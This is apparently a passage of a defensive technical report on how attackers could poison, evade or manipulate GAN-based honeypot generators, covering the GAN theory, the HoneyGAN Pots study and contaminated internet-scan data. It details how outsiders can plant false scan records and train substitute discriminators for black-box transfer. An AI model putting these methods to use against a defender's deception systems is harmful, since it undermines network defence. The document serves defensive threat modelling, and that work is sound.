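# Poisoning, discriminator evasion and feedback manipulation in GAN-based honeypot systems

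## How a GAN makes honeypots, and where outsiders can affect it

A honeypot is a computer, service or record with no legitimate use, placed so that any contact with it reveals an intruder. Engineers traditionally build honeypots by hand or from open-source templates. Researchers have also tried generating them with machine learning, including generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of neural networks that learns from records of real machines and then produces artificial records. A decoy is one configuration or response that such a system produces.

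A GAN imitates its training data, and in a honeypot system outsiders supply much of that data. They can interfere in three ways. Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. Discriminator evasion means getting false samples past the discriminator, the part of the GAN that distinguishes real samples from generated ones. Feedback manipulation means interacting with a deployed honeypot in ways that corrupt the signals it learns from. Which of these an outsider can attempt depends on how the defender has built the system.

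### Honeypots and levels of interaction

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots that use language models, dates honeypots to at least the 1980s. A honeypot takes up time that attackers would otherwise spend on real machines. It also lets defenders study intruders' methods without searching for them among ordinary events in the log, because nobody has a legitimate reason to connect. Defenders therefore tend to treat everything in a honeypot's log as genuine hostile activity, and an attacker who knows this can deliberately add entries to it.

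Honeypots differ in how much of a real system they offer. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a honeypot study of attacks on exposed language-model servers, defines a low-interaction honeypot as one that emulates the skeleton of a service, a medium-interaction honeypot as one that provides part of its functions, and a high-interaction honeypot as one that exposes a full system. More interaction makes a honeypot more convincing and more dangerous to run. An intruder who takes over a high-interaction honeypot controls a real computer and can use it to attack others. Low-interaction honeypots carry little of that risk, but experts cited by Bridges and colleagues doubt that they will ever convince a skilled human.

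Even automated attackers can spot a carelessly configured low-interaction honeypot. Many operators leave open-source honeypot software on its default settings, so thousands of decoys give the same recognisable responses. Bridges and colleagues describe one study in which researchers wrote 20 signatures for such responses and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet. Recognising honeypots by features like these is called fingerprinting. The obvious remedy is to give each decoy its own believable configuration: an operating system, a set of open ports, and a service behind each port. In *HoneyGAN Pots*, Gabrys, Silva and Bilinski (2024) used a GAN to generate these configurations, and as far as they knew, they were the first to do so.

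### The generator and the discriminator

The first of the two networks, the generator, turns random noise into artificial samples, here descriptions of machines. The other, the discriminator, scores samples as real or generated, and its scores train the generator. The standard objective is a game over a single value V, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

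$$\min_{G}\max_{D} V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

G is the generator and D is the discriminator. x is a record from the real data, and p_r is the distribution of that data. The noise z is a list of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution p_z. (Gabrys and colleagues print p_g here, their symbol for the generator's output, but it should be the noise distribution.) G(z) is the artificial record that G makes from z. D(x) and D(G(z)) are the discriminator's scores, each between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning certainty that the record is real. 𝔼 means an average over many draws, and log is the natural logarithm.

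In each round of training, the program takes a batch of real records and has the generator make a batch of false ones. It adjusts the discriminator so that scores rise on the real records and fall on the false ones, which raises both terms of V. It then holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that the false records score higher, which lowers the second term. The generator never receives a real record and learns about real machines only through the discriminator's scores, so anyone who can distort those scores during training can misdirect the generator.

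For a fixed generator, a little calculus gives the best possible discriminator. At each record x it must maximise p_r(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), where p_g(x) is how often the generator produces x. Setting the derivative to zero yields

$$D^{*}(x)=\frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)}$$

The discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to a record that is three times as common in the training data as in the generator's output. When the generator's output matches the training data exactly, every record scores 0.5, and the scores no longer help the generator improve.

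Under this ratio, a record counts as real to the extent that it is common in the training data, whether or not it is authentic. Suppose an attacker supplies a share ε of the training set (the poisoning rate), where the planted records follow a distribution q and honest records follow p. The networks then train on the mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, and a perfect generator would reproduce the planted records at exactly the rate ε. But practical GANs drop some rare patterns and overproduce others, so finding the effect of a given ε takes an experiment.

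The ratio is also undefined for a record that appears in neither the training data nor the generator's output. A trained discriminator will still score such a record, but its training does not determine what that score should be. This matters to a defender who later reuses the discriminator to filter incoming data.

HoneyGAN Pots uses a GAN variant called WGAN-GP. Its discriminator returns an unbounded number instead of a probability, and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated records. This gap estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability that would turn one distribution into the other. The estimate works only if scores change gradually between similar records, so training adds a penalty, λ(‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)². Here ∇D is the gradient of the score, x̂ is a point between a real and a generated record, ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length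 and λ sets the penalty's strength. WGAN-GP trains more steadily because the generator keeps receiving a useful signal even when the discriminator separates the two sets easily. The exact ratio above no longer applies, but the training set still defines what counts as real.

A conditional GAN gives the generator a label along with the noise, and the discriminator a label along with each record, so that an operator can request a particular class, such as a given operating system. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a review of 185 studies of GAN-based defences, lists WGAN-GP, for stable training, and conditional GANs, for targeted synthesis, among the notable advances. The labels also let an attacker target a single class by concentrating planted records there.

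### HoneyGAN Pots: data, design and results

Gabrys and colleagues, of the US Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, took 378,973 device configurations from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records the devices that respond. Each configuration lists the device's open ports (the numbered addresses at which it accepts connections), the service on each port and, where Shodan had one, a standard product identifier called a CPE.

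The classes in the collection vary widely in size. MikroTik routers account for 119,478 records and Windows Server for 104,584, while QTS, the operating system of QNAP storage devices, accounts for 1,674. An outsider who added 186 false QTS records would control a tenth of that class but only about 0.05% of the whole set. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it is a share of one class or of the whole set.

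The model works on grids, so each configuration becomes a grid of zeros and ones with 64 rows and 32 columns. Two columns encode the operating system and its build. The other 30 each stand for one of the ports that were open most often in the paper's data, such as 22 for remote login or 443 for encrypted web traffic. Within a port's column, a one in the upper 32 rows marks the service and a one in the lower 32 rows marks its CPE. Every column holds two ones, so only 64 of the 2,048 cells are ones, and the paper lists this sparseness as a shortcoming.

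The grid covers, on average, more than 85% of the services running on each device, and the encoding discards the rest. The grid also omits the wording of greeting messages, the timing of replies and a machine's neighbours on the network. These omissions limit an attacker as well as the model, because a pattern planted in the scan data survives the encoding only if it consists of ports, services, products and operating systems that the grid can represent.

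Both networks are convolutional, like those used to generate images, and in effect they treat each machine as a small black-and-white picture. Gabrys and colleagues updated the discriminator three times for every generator update, used batches of 64 configurations and set λ to 10. They trained an unconditional model that generates any kind of device, a conditional model that takes an operating system as its label, and another that takes a device type such as webserver, database or router. One pass through the data takes 5,922 batches. The published step counts are 5,922 for the operating-system model, 11,844 for the unconditional one and 23,688 for the device-type one, which would be one, two and four passes if each step drew one fresh batch. A false record that appears only once would then have very few chances to influence the result.

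To measure quality, the authors used precision and recall for distributions. Precision asks how much of the generator's output looks like real data, and recall asks how much of the real data's variety the generator covers. Formally, the generated distribution P_G has precision α and recall β against a reference distribution P_R if the two share a component μ such that

$$P_R=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_R,\qquad P_G=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_G$$

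where ν_R and ν_G are whatever is left over on each side. The same model can achieve many pairs (α, β), because claiming wider coverage usually means accepting lower precision.

The unconditional model reached a precision above 0.8 at a recall of 0.75. The models that allowed control over the output did somewhat worse. The operating-system model never exceeded a precision of 0.80 once recall passed 0.55, and the device-type model did not exceed 0.75 at a recall of 0.75. These figures are decent for a first attempt, but the reference distribution also came from Shodan, so the test measures how closely the output matches the scan and does not show whether the scan data were genuine.

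The weakest result is about variety. Gabrys and colleagues drew increasingly large samples from the real data and from the unconditional model, then counted the distinct combinations of port, service and operating system in each.

| Configurations drawn | Distinct, real data | Distinct, generated | Generated ones that match a real configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 406 | 295 | 247 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 465 | 536 |
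| 2,500 | 1,602 | 837 | 1,280 |
| 5,000 | 2,844 | 1,209 | 2,514 |

Of 5,000 real configurations, 57% were distinct, compared with 24% of 5,000 generated ones. The gap widens with every increase in sample size, which is a drawback for a method meant to produce large numbers of diverse decoys. Half of the generated configurations exactly matched a real one. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible cause, because the training data for both networks included duplicate records.

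Both findings matter for security, although the paper does not test for attacks. An attacker has fewer configurations to learn if the model keeps generating the same ones. A model that copies training records may also copy records that an attacker planted, and the attacker would then know in advance what some of the decoys look like.

Finally, Honeyd, an established program that simulates low-interaction honeypots, turned configurations into working decoys. Checkpot, a tool that helps researchers check whether they have set up a honeypot properly, then gave the decoys a score called Karma. The 5,000 generated decoys averaged 491.6, and 5,000 decoys that copied real configurations averaged 504.9. A publicly available low-interaction honeypot scored 60.

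The most informative comparison is between 491.6 and 504.9, because Honeyd ran both sets and only the configurations differed. Generated configurations did almost as well as copied ones, but no better. On this evidence, the GAN saves the defender from storing a library of configurations but adds no realism beyond what copying provides. The score of 60 belongs to one other honeypot running different software, so it is weak evidence about GANs. No attacker, human or automated, took part. The paper's conclusion that its decoys withstand current honeypot detection systems is a broad claim to base on a single checking tool.

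### GAN-based deception since, and the turn to language models

HoneyGAN Pots presents its work as a first effort. The GAN is trained once, on a fixed snapshot, which makes it a simpler target than the systems some researchers now propose.

Other projects have used GANs to fake different parts of a network. *GAN-AIIPot* (Mfogo, Zemkoho and colleagues) combines a GAN with a language model to generate the responses of internet-connected household and industrial devices. *Defensive Deception in Enterprise Networks* (Zhu, 2024) generates fake network flows to mislead an intruder who is already inside the network and watching the traffic, and the discriminator stands in for that intruder during training. The MiragePkt system in VCU MUSIC Lab's *AI-Based Tactics for Advanced Network Deception* generates individual packets byte by byte. The lab published on the project in 2022, before HoneyGAN Pots.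 *Deception-Based Defense Against Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Masse, Benslimane and colleagues, 2025) uses GAN-based deception outside honeypots, to protect a model that many parties train jointly without pooling their data.

It is unclear how many of these systems have been used outside the laboratory. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues found a significant gap between proof of concept and operational use across GAN-based defences, and found that the research relies heavily on outdated datasets and on attacks that do not adapt to the defence. There is correspondingly little evidence about attacks on GAN honeypots in the field.

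Most recent generative honeypots use large language models instead of GANs. Bridges and colleagues describe a flurry of such work since late 2022. *SPADE* (2025) covers using language models to generate honeypots, fake documents and honeytokens (planted records that raise an alarm when someone uses them). In *Cyber Deception through LLM-Driven Infrastructure as Code*, a master's thesis from the academic year 2025/26, Benedetti fine-tunes a language model to generate honeypots suited to their surroundings, which is close to what HoneyGAN Pots used a GAN to do.

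### Who can touch each stage

A generative deception pipeline collects data, trains a generative model, deploys the model's decoys, records what intruders do and updates the model. Outsiders' access differs greatly from stage to stage.

**Collection** is the most exposed stage. A scanning service records whatever a machine sends back, so anyone who runs an internet-facing machine can falsify a small part of the dataset without breaking into anything. False records can also come from people who aren't targeting the GAN. Mfogo and colleagues point out that an earlier honeypot, which learned its responses from internet scans, may have learned some of them from other people's honeypots. Outsiders can also affect the labels. Gabrys and colleagues labelled a device a webserver if the name of the scanning module in its Shodan record contained "http", and a database if it contained "sql". Under that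 rule, whoever runs a machine can choose its label by choosing which services to run.

**Training** happens on the defender's own computers, where an outsider normally has no direct access, so an attacker influences it through the data. An attacker could also tamper with open-source libraries or ready-made models before the defender downloads them. This supply-chain risk applies to every machine-learning system and calls for the usual software precautions.

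At **acceptance**, the defender decides whether a trained model or an individual decoy is good enough to use. Outsiders cannot take part in this decision, but they may have influenced the reference data used to make it. If those data come from the same scan as the training data, planted records count as real in both sets, and the quality scores stay high. To prevent this, the defender can set aside a trusted reference set, a smaller body of data whose origin has been verified, and use it to check the rest. If the defender uses the discriminator as a filter, an attacker may also be able to affect what it accepts by crafting data that manipulates its scores.

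**Deployment** exposes the decoys to anyone who can reach them over the network. That means everyone if a decoy is on the public internet, but only employees and intruders who have already broken in if it is inside a company's network. The second group is much smaller but more capable on average. Visitors in either group can examine decoys, compare them with each other and test for signs of simulation.

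**Logging** records what visitors do, so visitors partly determine what the log contains. Bridges and colleagues note that real-world deployments mostly attract high volumes of unsophisticated attacks, which means the log of an internet-facing honeypot largely records repetitive activity by automated scripts. Anyone able to run enough scripts could change the mix of activity in the log.

**Retraining** feeds the logs, or measures computed from them such as session length, back into the model. Outsiders who can influence the logs can then influence future decoys. HoneyGAN Pots has no such loop and only proposes, as future work, decoys that depend on the behaviour of suspected attackers. Bridges and colleagues likewise include self-improving feedback loops in their research roadmap. GAN-AIIPot comes closer, since it passes unfamiliar requests to real devices and collects their answers as new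 data. A defender who trains the model once on a snapshot and never updates it prevents any outside influence at this stage, but the decoys become outdated.

### Threats, access and aims

Attackers may want four things from such a system. The most immediate is to recognise decoys and avoid them. The second is to make the decoys useless against all attackers, for instance by filling the training data with machines so implausible that nobody attacks the decoys modelled on them. The third is to leave the decoys working but corrupt the defender's intelligence, so that the defender infers the wrong methods or culprits from the logs. The fourth is to reach real devices through the honeypot, which is possible only where the design connects the two.

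| Threat | Access the attacker needs | Aims it can serve | Stages affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | A way to add records to the data source, such as running machines that scanning services will index | Recognise decoys, by planting a pattern and looking for it later; make decoys useless | Enters at collection or through logs; takes effect in training and retraining |
| Discriminator evasion | A way to submit data, plus knowledge of the discriminator or a similar model to practise on | Get planted records past a filter, in order to recognise decoys or make them useless; slip false entries into the defender's intelligence | Training; acceptance; any later stage where the discriminator filters data |
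| Feedback manipulation | A network connection to a deployed decoy, and a system that learns from visitors | Corrupt the defender's intelligence; teach the system to produce useless decoys; reach real devices, if the system forwards requests to them | Enters at deployment; takes effect in logging and retraining |

The threats can combine. False log entries become poisoned training data once the defender retrains on them, and attackers often use evasion to get poisoned data past a filter. The threats differ most in how hard they are to carry out. Anyone who can connect to an internet-facing decoy can influence its log, but evasion takes some knowledge of a model that the defender has no reason to publish.

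These categories match the standard frameworks fairly well, though feedback manipulation fits less easily. The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 100-2, is set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This report uses "poisoning" for what NIST calls data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The taxonomy distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from targeted and backdoor poisoning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone supplies a secret trigger.

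The framework separates generative AI from predictive AI, and a GAN falls under both. Vassilev and colleagues class GANs as generative AI but cover evasion under predictive AI. They define evasion as altering the inputs to a deployed model so that it gives the wrong answer. A discriminator that filters records counts as a predictive model, so evading it is ordinary evasion. When the same crafted records go into training, the attack is also poisoning. The framework has no separate heading for feedback manipulation. The closest match is Vassilev and colleagues' point that attackers can poison the later stages of language-model training, which use feedback from large numbers of people.

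The other common reference is *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that the non-profit MITRE keeps up to date. Its July 2026 release accommodates feedback better, because the entry for Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) now covers the manipulation of "feedback and data-collection processes" as well as the data themselves. Discriminator evasion falls under Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), and Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) covers the preparation for it. Three other entries describe aims in the table. Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) covers hostile inputs that degrade a model over time. Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) covers floods of data that waste analysts' time. Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) covers manipulation that makes a dataset less useful and less trusted, as corrupting a honeypot log does.

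A team writing a threat model can cite these entries. MITRE rates the maturity of data poisoning and model evasion as "Realized" and that of chaff data as only "Feasible", but these ratings describe AI systems in general and are not evidence that anyone has attacked a GAN-based honeypot.

In the NIST scheme, Vassilev and colleagues separate white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about it, with a range of gray-box attackers in between. Someone who has data distributed like the training data and knows how the model represents them is a gray-box attacker. An attacker facing a system modelled on HoneyGAN Pots would start with this knowledge, because Shodan's records are available to others and the paper gives the list of ports, the layout of the grid and the training settings. An outsider could use these to train a similar GAN and practise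 on its discriminator. MITRE calls this method Black-Box Transfer. Data crafted against a stand-in model often works on the original if the two models are similar enough. Keeping the trained model secret does not prevent this if both sides can use the same public scan data.

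## Collecting training data that outsiders can add to

Training a GAN on real machines requires records of many of them. Internet scans, which HoneyGAN Pots used, are the easiest source of these records but also the most open to outsiders, because a scan record is largely a copy of what the scanned machine sent.

### How scanners produce their records

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how their employer, Censys, a competitor of Shodan, builds its records. The scanner sends short probes to addresses and ports across the internet, then reconnects to those that answer and works out which protocol each service uses. If it completes that protocol's opening exchange, or handshake, it saves the details as a structured record. Software then compares the record with just over 10,000 fingerprints and adds labels such as manufacturer, model and software version. Censys repeats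 the exchange at least once a day and drops a service 72 hours after it stops responding.

Shodan works in a broadly similar way. It stores each response as a "banner", a structured description of the device (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025, *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*).

None of these steps shows whether the response is true. Censys' *Unmasking Deception* acknowledges that scanners record a service "exactly as presented by the host". An administrator can configure an Apache web server to identify itself as Nginx, a competing product. The labelling software mostly matches patterns in the response, so the false name ends up in the labels.

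It takes little effort to get scanners to notice a fake machine. In September 2024, Durumeric and colleagues put 100 honeypots on Google's cloud and timed the scanners' first connections. Censys took 12.3 hours on average and Shodan 76.5. *HoneySat* (2025), which presents a honeypot that imitates satellite systems, reports that Shodan indexed its decoys along with their banners and tagged none of them as honeypots. The researchers had not tampered with Shodan. An attacker could do the same with invented machines, and would mainly have to pay for the servers and keep them online until the builder downloads the data.

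Scanners also misidentify services without any attacker's involvement. Shodan identified CODESYS, a software suite for industrial controllers, by searching responses on one port for the words "operating" and "system". Hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers meet that test, so an attacker could pass it without imitating CODESYS. In August 2024 Shodan reported 216,000 CODESYS services, of which Durumeric and colleagues could confirm 2,600.

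### False records already in the data

Other people's honeypots have been getting into scan data for years. For *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Jacob Baines of the security company VulnCheck tried in early 2024 to count the internet-facing servers running Confluence, a workplace collaboration program that attackers were then exploiting. Baines started with a Shodan search for a distinctive Confluence header, which returned about 241,000 hosts. One of them also displayed the icon of an F5 network device and identified itself as a QNAP storage device. Someone had combined the three so that the decoy would appear in searches for each.

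Baines narrowed the search by requiring a session cookie and then a fragment of the genuine login page. Many of the remaining hosts shared a single session identifier, which real servers would not do, so Baines removed those too, leaving about 4,200 hosts. The article's headline figures are at most 4,000 real servers and more than 235,000 honeypots. Even the 4,000 may include what Baines calls "very very good honeypots". A GAN trained on the original search results would have learned almost entirely from honeypots.

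False records can also appear quickly. Censys (2024) describes a surge of hosts imitating Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access gateway with newly announced vulnerabilities. Censys saw one such host on February 2, 2024, 260 within a day and about 17,900 by February 7. The number of apparent Ivanti hosts rose from about 26,000 to 41,800, so more than two in five were false. Most ran on Amazon's cloud and had certificate names that a program had assembled from word lists, such as "staging.siemens.today-oil.ca". Censys began labelling them differently on February 15. A builder who took a snapshot in the week before would have received thousands of false gateways with no warning.

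An earlier case gives the clearest sign of intent. In September 2023 Censys found 27,252 hosts that each sent a header listing hundreds of products. The operator had copied the text from the detection rules of Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. Censys thought many of these hosts were simple homemade honeypots. It also found a software repository containing samples that, according to their description, "contaminate cyberspace asset search engines". Only about seven hosts online at the time matched them.

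The broadest count of honeypots covers industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power grids and water supplies. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) took six snapshots of Censys data between January 2024 and January 2025. They kept only hosts that had completed a handshake in one of 17 industrial protocols, which left about 150,000 in the latest snapshot. They suspected that 15% of these hosts were honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025.

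These percentages depend on the rules for classifying a host as a honeypot. A host that matched a known honeypot signature counted as a honeypot with high confidence. A host at a hosting provider, or with more than 30 open ports, counted with medium confidence, because industrial controllers rarely sit in data centres or run dozens of services. Weaker signs, such as more than 10 open ports or a university address, gave low confidence alone and medium confidence together. Without the low-confidence cases, the April figure falls from 15% to about 10%.

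The rules can undercount or overcount honeypots. A honeypot on a company network with one open port and no known signature would pass as real. Emily Austin of Censys said in SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots* that using network type may explain why the honeypot figures are higher than Censys usually sees, though Austin considered the approach reasonable overall.

The proportion of suspected honeypots also varies widely between protocols. In April 2024, Mladenov and colleagues suspected that honeypots made up 61% of hosts running WDBRPC, a debugging protocol, and 92% of those running ProConOS, a controller system. A conditional GAN trained on these data would mostly imitate honeypots when generating ProConOS controllers.

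More recent work has not settled how much of the data is false. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 exposed industrial devices through Shodan in 2025 and warned that Shodan's honeypot tags give only a lower bound on the number of honeypots. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a study of exposed medical-imaging servers, criticises an earlier count of 3,806 such servers because its author filtered out honeypots without explaining how. In August 2026 BleepingComputer reported that Shadowserver had counted more than 12,100 exposed Zimbra email servers, and noted that nobody knew how many were honeypots (reproduced in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*).

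This evidence proves that outsiders can get large numbers of false records within days into the sources a builder would use, but not that anyone has done so to attack a GAN.

### How far to trust banner data

A scanning service can draw wrong conclusions from a banner even when the banner is genuine. Huang, Griffioen and colleagues tested this in *Trust but Verify* (USENIX Security, 2025) for one kind of label, the tag that marks a machine as having a known vulnerability. A scanning service can infer the vulnerability from the software version in the banner, or it can send a harmless test request and see how the machine responds.

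Huang and colleagues compared three commercial services, Shodan, ONYPHE and LeakIX, on 37 vulnerabilities. They collected 104,930 address-port pairs that Shodan had tagged with at least one of the vulnerabilities. Between July 28 and August 17, 2024, they scanned the whole set five times with Nuclei, which sends test requests, and discarded results that changed between scans.

For 18 of the 21 vulnerabilities in this part of the comparison, Nuclei's results contradicted more than 95% of Shodan's banner-based tags. Tags based on test requests did better. For 11 of 17 vulnerabilities, Nuclei confirmed more than 90% of Shodan's tags, although for 10 of them it found between 2 and 36 times as many vulnerable machines as Shodan did. Shodan checked two vulnerabilities by both methods, and for each one the two lists had no machines in common.

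The services also disagreed with each other. Shodan and ONYPHE had 10 vulnerabilities in common, and for 8 of them they disagreed about more machines than they agreed on. LeakIX matched the other scanners on an average of 1.86% of detections. The paper attributes this low overlap to LeakIX's focus on other kinds of security flaw.

Nuclei can be wrong too, so Huang and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They put 43 software installations online for a week, 19 of them vulnerable and 24 not. Nuclei found 15 of the 19 and raised no false alarms. Shodan found 12 and returned nothing for nine installations. It also raised two false alarms, both for installations that reported the same version as a vulnerable one but were patched or safely configured. ONYPHE tracked only two of the ten vulnerabilities involved and was right about eight of nine installations. LeakIX returned too few results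 to judge.

In both false alarms, the version was correct but the inference from it was wrong, so the study does not show that 95% of banners are false. The sample was also small compared with the 8,199 vulnerabilities that Shodan tracks by banner. The study does show that errors build up with each step away from the original response. HoneyGAN Pots did not train on vulnerability tags, but it used CPE product identifiers, which services often derive from banners too. A builder should prefer fields that come from a completed handshake, treat product identifiers with some caution, and avoid selecting training data by banner-based vulnerability tags.

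### Choosing a source

Alternatives to scan data are harder for outsiders to tamper with, but they cover fewer kinds of machine or cost more.

| Source | In its favour | Against it | How an outsider could add false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scans | Wide variety of machines, set up by many different owners; low cost | Honeypots, outdated entries and wrong labels; attackers can study the same data | Put a machine online |
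| The organisation's own inventory | Known origin; decoys will resemble the machines around them | Small; decoys can reveal real configurations | Break into a listed machine or the inventory system |
| Vendor firmware, run in a laboratory | Origin can be checked with the vendor; full responses, including details that scans omit | Factory settings instead of real use; no information on how common each device is | Tamper with the firmware before the builder gets it |
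| Purchased data | History, labels and some cleaning by specialists | Cost; restrictions on access; partly secret methods | Put a machine online, if the seller collects data by scanning |

The main danger of training on an inventory is that the model may copy it. HoneyGAN Pots often reproduced real configurations, which did little harm because they came from a public scan. If they came from the organisation's own network, an intruder could learn from the decoys which products and versions the organisation runs, and prepare attacks on the real machines. The builder can remove names, serial numbers and exact versions before training, but this makes the decoys less convincing. It is usually safer to keep the inventory out of the training set and use it to check other data.

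Buying data doesn't stop outsiders from adding to it, because most sellers also record whatever machines send. Paid data may be fresher, though. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 92% of the services listed by Censys were still online when they checked, compared with 68% for Shodan and 10% for ZoomEye, but they were comparing their employer's product with its competitors. Freshness matters less for training a GAN than for finding vulnerable machines, since a server that went offline last week is still a good training example. But some of ZoomEye's entries were more than three years old, and decoys modelled on those could look dated.

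Buyers should also ask how the seller chooses what to scan. Censys scans where it predicts services are likely to be, and Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the data and prevents them from explaining exactly why some services appear. Censys also restricts access to control-system data by default, to keep it from attackers, so a builder of industrial decoys may have to justify a request for it.

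### Screening the records

Whichever source the builder chooses, the first step is to keep the original records, with their addresses, collection dates and the queries that produced them. The grid in HoneyGAN Pots cannot store certificate names, which were among the main clues that exposed the false Ivanti hosts. A builder who kept only the encoded grids could not have found and removed those hosts after Censys identified what they were.

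The builder can accept a machine only if it appears in several snapshots taken weeks apart. This would have stopped the Ivanti surge for at least a while, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to wait. It can also exclude real machines, because their addresses change. Only 68% of the addresses that Mladenov and colleagues classified as real industrial devices in January 2024 were still in the data that April. Most of the changes were on the networks of internet providers, which often reassign customers' addresses. A rented cloud server can keep its address for as long as someone pays for it, so a long waiting period may remove more real devices than honeypots.

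**Agreement between scanners.** Requiring two services to report the same machine catches errors made by one of them, such as Shodan's CODESYS labels. It doesn't catch a machine that sends the same false response to both, as the test honeypots on Google's cloud could easily have done. It also discards a lot of data. Durumeric and colleagues found that each competing service had only 39% to 57% of the active hosts Censys had confirmed.

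**Capping how many records any one network or owner can contribute** makes bulk poisoning harder. Two Amazon networks held almost 40% of the industrial honeypots that Mladenov and colleagues identified with medium or high confidence. A cap per machine also helps. Censys' *Moving Beyond the Noise by Filtering Internet Pseudo Services* reports that 0.2% of hosts offer so many fake services that including them can change the count of web services by more than 50%.

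But real devices also cluster. Five internet providers held about a quarter of the apparently real industrial systems, so a strict cap would distort what looks normal. A network also doesn't correspond to a single owner, since thousands of customers share Amazon's addresses and one attacker can rent servers from several companies. Removing duplicate configurations stops an attacker from gaining weight by repeating one record, but it gives each distinct false record as much weight as a very common real one.

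**Active verification.** The builder can connect to a sample of the machines and test how they behave. Requiring a completed handshake removes a lot of noise. Mladenov and colleagues found that a search by open port alone returned about 23 times as many hosts as one that required a handshake. More specific tests can go out of date. When they tried a published test for Conpot, a widely used industrial honeypot, on 70 hosts they had already recognised as Conpot by other means, it identified two of them.

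Good honeypots complete handshakes, so a completed handshake doesn't prove that a system is real. An attacker can also run genuine software in a deliberately odd combination, which would pass any test of authenticity. There are ethical limits to checking, too. The earlier medical-imaging count involved retrieving patient records from exposed servers, and *Is That Really My X-Ray?* rejects that method.

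Removing hosts that match known honeypot signatures takes little effort and is worth doing, but it finds only careless or familiar honeypots. Of the 20,342 suspected honeypots in the April 2024 data, 1,713 matched a signature. A scanning service's own labels do better, since Censys had marked 68.7% of the suspects as suspicious in some way. Shodan's John Matherly told SecurityWeek that it now removes industrial honeypots from search results automatically, which helps, but the dataset's builder can't see what it removed.

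Labels can also wrongly mark addresses as honeypots. *The strange case of Great honeypot of China* (Kopriva, 2023) reports that in April 2023 the number of addresses Shodan classed as honeypots in one Chinese academic network jumped from about 600 to more than 7.5 million. Kopriva thought a classification error was the most likely explanation. A dataset builder who deleted every tagged address that month would have lost any real machines among them. An attacker who plants records to mislead a GAN doesn't need honeypot software, so honeypot signatures may not detect those records.

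The builder can assemble a trusted reference set of verified machines from the organisation's inventory, a laboratory or owners who have confirmed their machines. The builder can then compare how often each configuration appears in this set and in the scan, and investigate those that are much more common in the scan.

Owners are slow to confirm whether a device is real or a decoy. Mladenov and colleagues wrote to several organisations about devices on their networks. A large energy company confirmed that one was real, and a Dutch research network confirmed that four were researchers' decoys. Four German industrial plants had not replied after 90 days.

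A small reference set also misses rare machines. If a type of machine makes up a share s of the real population, a random sample of n machines contains none of that type with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. QTS storage devices made up 0.44% of the HoneyGAN Pots data. If that reflects their true share, the builder would need about 680 verified machines for a 95% chance of including at least one. An inventory is also not a random sample of the internet, so a configuration's absence from it justifies a closer look at the record but not its rejection. A reference set covers the rarest classes worst, and those are the classes where an attacker needs the fewest false records.

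## How much false data it takes to change what a GAN generates

Screening will not catch every false record, so a builder needs to know how much harm the rest can do. A perfect generator would produce false records as often as they appear in its training data, but real generators can produce them more or less often. In the few experiments on GANs, clear effects mostly appeared once the attacker controlled between 10% and 25% of the relevant data, which may be a single small class.

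### The ideal case

With a share ε of planted records, the networks train on the mixture p_r = (1 − ε)p + εq introduced earlier, where p is the distribution of honest records and q that of planted ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced GANs, proved what the generator learns from such a set. They put the best possible discriminator, D*, back into the training objective V, which gives

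$$V(D^{*},G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_r\,\|\,p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With m as the average of the two distributions, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_r\,\|\,p_g)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{m(x)}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{m(x)}\right]$$

This quantity is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training the generator lowers V, so its best result is p_g = p_r, where p_r includes the planted records.

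The formula also gives the penalty for ignoring the planted records. Suppose the generator reproduces the honest data perfectly but never produces a planted record, and the planted records look like nothing in the honest data. For a small poisoning rate ε, V is then about ε log 2 above its minimum, which is 0.07 at a rate of 10% and 0.0003 at 0.05%. The theory therefore gives no safe level of contamination, but the penalty for ignoring the planted records shrinks along with their share of the data.

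### What real training changes

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed unlimited model capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks can represent only some distributions, and training the discriminator to completion at each step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting.

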